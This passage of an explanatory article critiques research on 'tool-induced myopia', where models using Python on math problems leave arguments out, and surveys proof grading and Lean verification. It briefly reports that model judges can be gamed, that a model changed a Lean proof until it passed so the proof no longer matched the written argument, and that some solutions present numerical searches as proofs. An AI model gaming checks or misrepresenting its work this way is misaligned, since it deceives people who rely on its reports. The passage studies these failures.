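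Megagon Labs, the company where the researchers work, writes in its summary, *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, that tool-free models "outperform tool-augmented models by up to 41.5%". This is a relative difference, but it is easy to misread as percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini won 58.6% of comparisons without Python and 41.4% with it, a difference of 17.2 percentage points, and 58.6 is 41.5% more than 41.4. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4 won about 42% more often *with* Python.

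o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four-fifths of the total gain in accuracy, and they are the two models whose solutions the judge did not like less with Python. For the other five, Python added an average of only 1.3 points, and the tool-free versions won about 55% of comparisons. These results don't look like a trade in which a model gives up good reasoning for more right answers. The models that gained the most answers did not lose on win rate, and those that lost on win rate gained few answers.

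The measures also conflict. Claude Opus 4's step score fell by 20 points with Python, although the judge preferred the solutions written with Python. GPT-4.1-mini has a step score of 93.0 and GPT-5 only 57.5, which is hard to believe as a ranking of their reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers do badly on long solutions from strong models.

Reasoning also appeared to get worse as models ran more code. The researchers grouped solutions by number of tool calls, from 0–3 up to 12 or more, and for most models the tool-free version won more often in the groups with more calls. But hard problems probably lead to more calls and also have longer proofs with more steps to miss. Program length and complexity showed no significant correlation with the miss rate, but that doesn't rule out problem difficulty as the cause.

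The most direct evidence of myopia comes from two of the researchers, who read 70 solutions, ten per model, and found it in 38 (54.3%). They had picked solutions that lost to the tool-free version, contained a step flagged as faulty, and had the highest miss rates, so the percentage doesn't estimate how common myopia is overall.

### Whether the measures capture reasoning

GPT-5 chose the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. For the win rate, it was told to penalize "fundamentally incorrect or unoriginal strategies". This could count against valid searches, because checking every case is unoriginal even when it is a complete proof. People checked only the choice of problems and the 70 selected solutions, so the win rates rest on GPT-5's judgment. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a benchmark for proof quality, has a similar problem. It acknowledges that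 no objective measure of quality exists, and its independent human check covered only 22 pairs of proofs for each aspect of quality.

Some models also reason in text that users never see. o4-mini or GPT-5 might prove a bound in hidden reasoning and leave it out of the answer, and the judge would then mark down the explanation instead of the reasoning. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the losses, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini don't use it, and their solutions also lost more often with Python.

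The miss rate penalizes any solution that takes a different route from the reference. Solutions without Python already missed 46.2% of the reference steps, and Python raised this by only 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a step for a reference solution with ten steps. This difference may come partly from which problems were counted. According to the instructions in *TIM*, Megagon Labs' released code, each run's miss rate is calculated from that run's own correct solutions, so the two averages cover different problems. o4-mini solved 193 more problems with Python than without it, and those were probably harder.

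It is also unclear whether the models should have given a proof. The olympiad problem says "Find the minimum possible value". A contestant knows that the markers expect a proof, but a model could reasonably read this as a request for a number, and a search may be enough for a user who needs only the number. The fault is clearer when a solution presents a search as a proof, as in "thus, the global minimum is 2/3", instead of reporting only that random sampling found nothing lower.

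The experiment supports a narrower claim, that models with Python sometimes leave out arguments a complete solution needs and that final-answer grading does not detect these omissions. It remains uncertain how often this happens and how much of it Python causes. The limit of final-answer grading also applies to Lin and Xu's evidence that tools extend what a model can solve, because their tests counted final answers too.

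### Two attempts at a remedy

The first remedy added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. GPT-4.1 generated the preferred solutions using the prompt with the extra sentence. It then created the rejected ones by rewriting parts of those solutions to rely too heavily on code, keeping the same results.

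| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Wins against ordinary Python version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| With Python | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With Python and extra sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| With Python and preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The extra sentence removed most of the accuracy that Python had added. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that it raised the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but those rates were measured against different opponents. The ordinary Python version had a 45.6% win rate against the tool-free version, and the prompted version had a 52.7% win rate against the ordinary Python version. Two equally good versions would each win 50%, so the improvement is 2.7 points, not 7.1.

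Preference training did better, with a win rate of 58.2% and the lowest miss rate. Its 0.6-point accuracy gain amounts to only six problems and could be chance. The instructions for writing the rejected solutions suggested stock phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model may have learned partly to avoid sounding as if it relied on code. Both remedies lowered the step score.

Researchers who care mainly about final answers have instead moved the reasoning into code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) introduces THINC, in which a model writes a brief plan and then reasons in code. The 4-billion-parameter version took 99.2% of its final answers directly from the interpreter. It averaged 78.1% on five competition tests, more than any of the systems it was compared with. Its solutions might look very poor by PyMath's standards, but this design does well when grading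 is based on final answers.

### Marking written proofs

A grader has to read the argument to reward it. Some benchmarks now grade written arguments as well as final answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* describes a set of recent competition problems where judges mark written proofs criterion by criterion, while problems with a final answer need only an answer check.

Human experts are still the standard, but they are slow and don't always agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between markers in competitions that mark proofs only as right or wrong. So a model judge that agrees with one marker 90% of the time may be about as consistent as a second human marker.

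Solutions to research problems take more work to grade. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid and Srivastava tested several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referee reports on the AI proofs. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, paid experts graded the proofs over two days at Harvard, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some proofs were so close to this standard that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

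Language models can mark olympiad proofs much more cheaply than human experts can. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. Their marks correlated highly, but the paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when individual marks matter. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that using a strong model, giving it a marking scheme for each problem and combining several judgments all improved the marking. By August 2026, the best open models did as well as leading closed ones on pass-or-fail marking, at 1–10% of the cost, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). Requiring all the judgments to agree reduced false positives, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

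Harder material still needs human graders. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, three experienced university teachers marked every answer to the 11 graduate-level proof problems because a model judge alone was not reliable enough. Model judges can also be gamed when they grade proofs, as they can when they check final answers. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests treating a gap between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of gaming.

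Models now do very well even under this kind of marking. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. A year earlier, the best models had scored 35 out of 42. But some AI proofs have become too long for anyone to mark. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, and the AI-written draft ran to 250,000 pages. Cutts's *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) describes how Alpöge published a four-page brief instead of a traditional written proof.

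### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step, and other programs can check the exported proof independently, as de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). The inequality at the start of the olympiad proof could look like this in Lean:

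```lean
import Mathlib

example (b : ℝ) (hb : 0 ≤ b) : 3 * b^2 ≤ b^3 + 4 := by
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (add_nonneg hb zero_le_one) (sq_nonneg (b - 2))]
```

The text before `:=` states the theorem, and the rest proves it from the fact that (b + 1)(b − 2)² is never negative. Lean would not accept a test of a thousand random values of b as a proof, but it can accept a search over cases if the proof also shows that no cases are left out.

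A model that writes Lean can submit an unfinished proof, read the errors and repair it, much as in ToRA's loop. Unlike in PyMath, the code it runs is the argument itself. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of 200 graduate-level problems, models that ran code more often tended to solve more of them, but the correlation was modest, and GPT-5 did well with very few runs.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Checking the statement can take a lot of work. For a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state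 the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that this code stated the main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

A correct Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written explanation, just as a correct final answer can. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof.

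Competition problems are easier to handle because their statements are short enough for a person to write and check in advance. Each statement must still include every condition the answer has to meet. For the olympiad problem, it must require both that S is never below the model's answer and that some choice of a, b, c and d makes S equal to that answer. Without the second condition, a model could answer 0 and correctly prove that S is never below 0.
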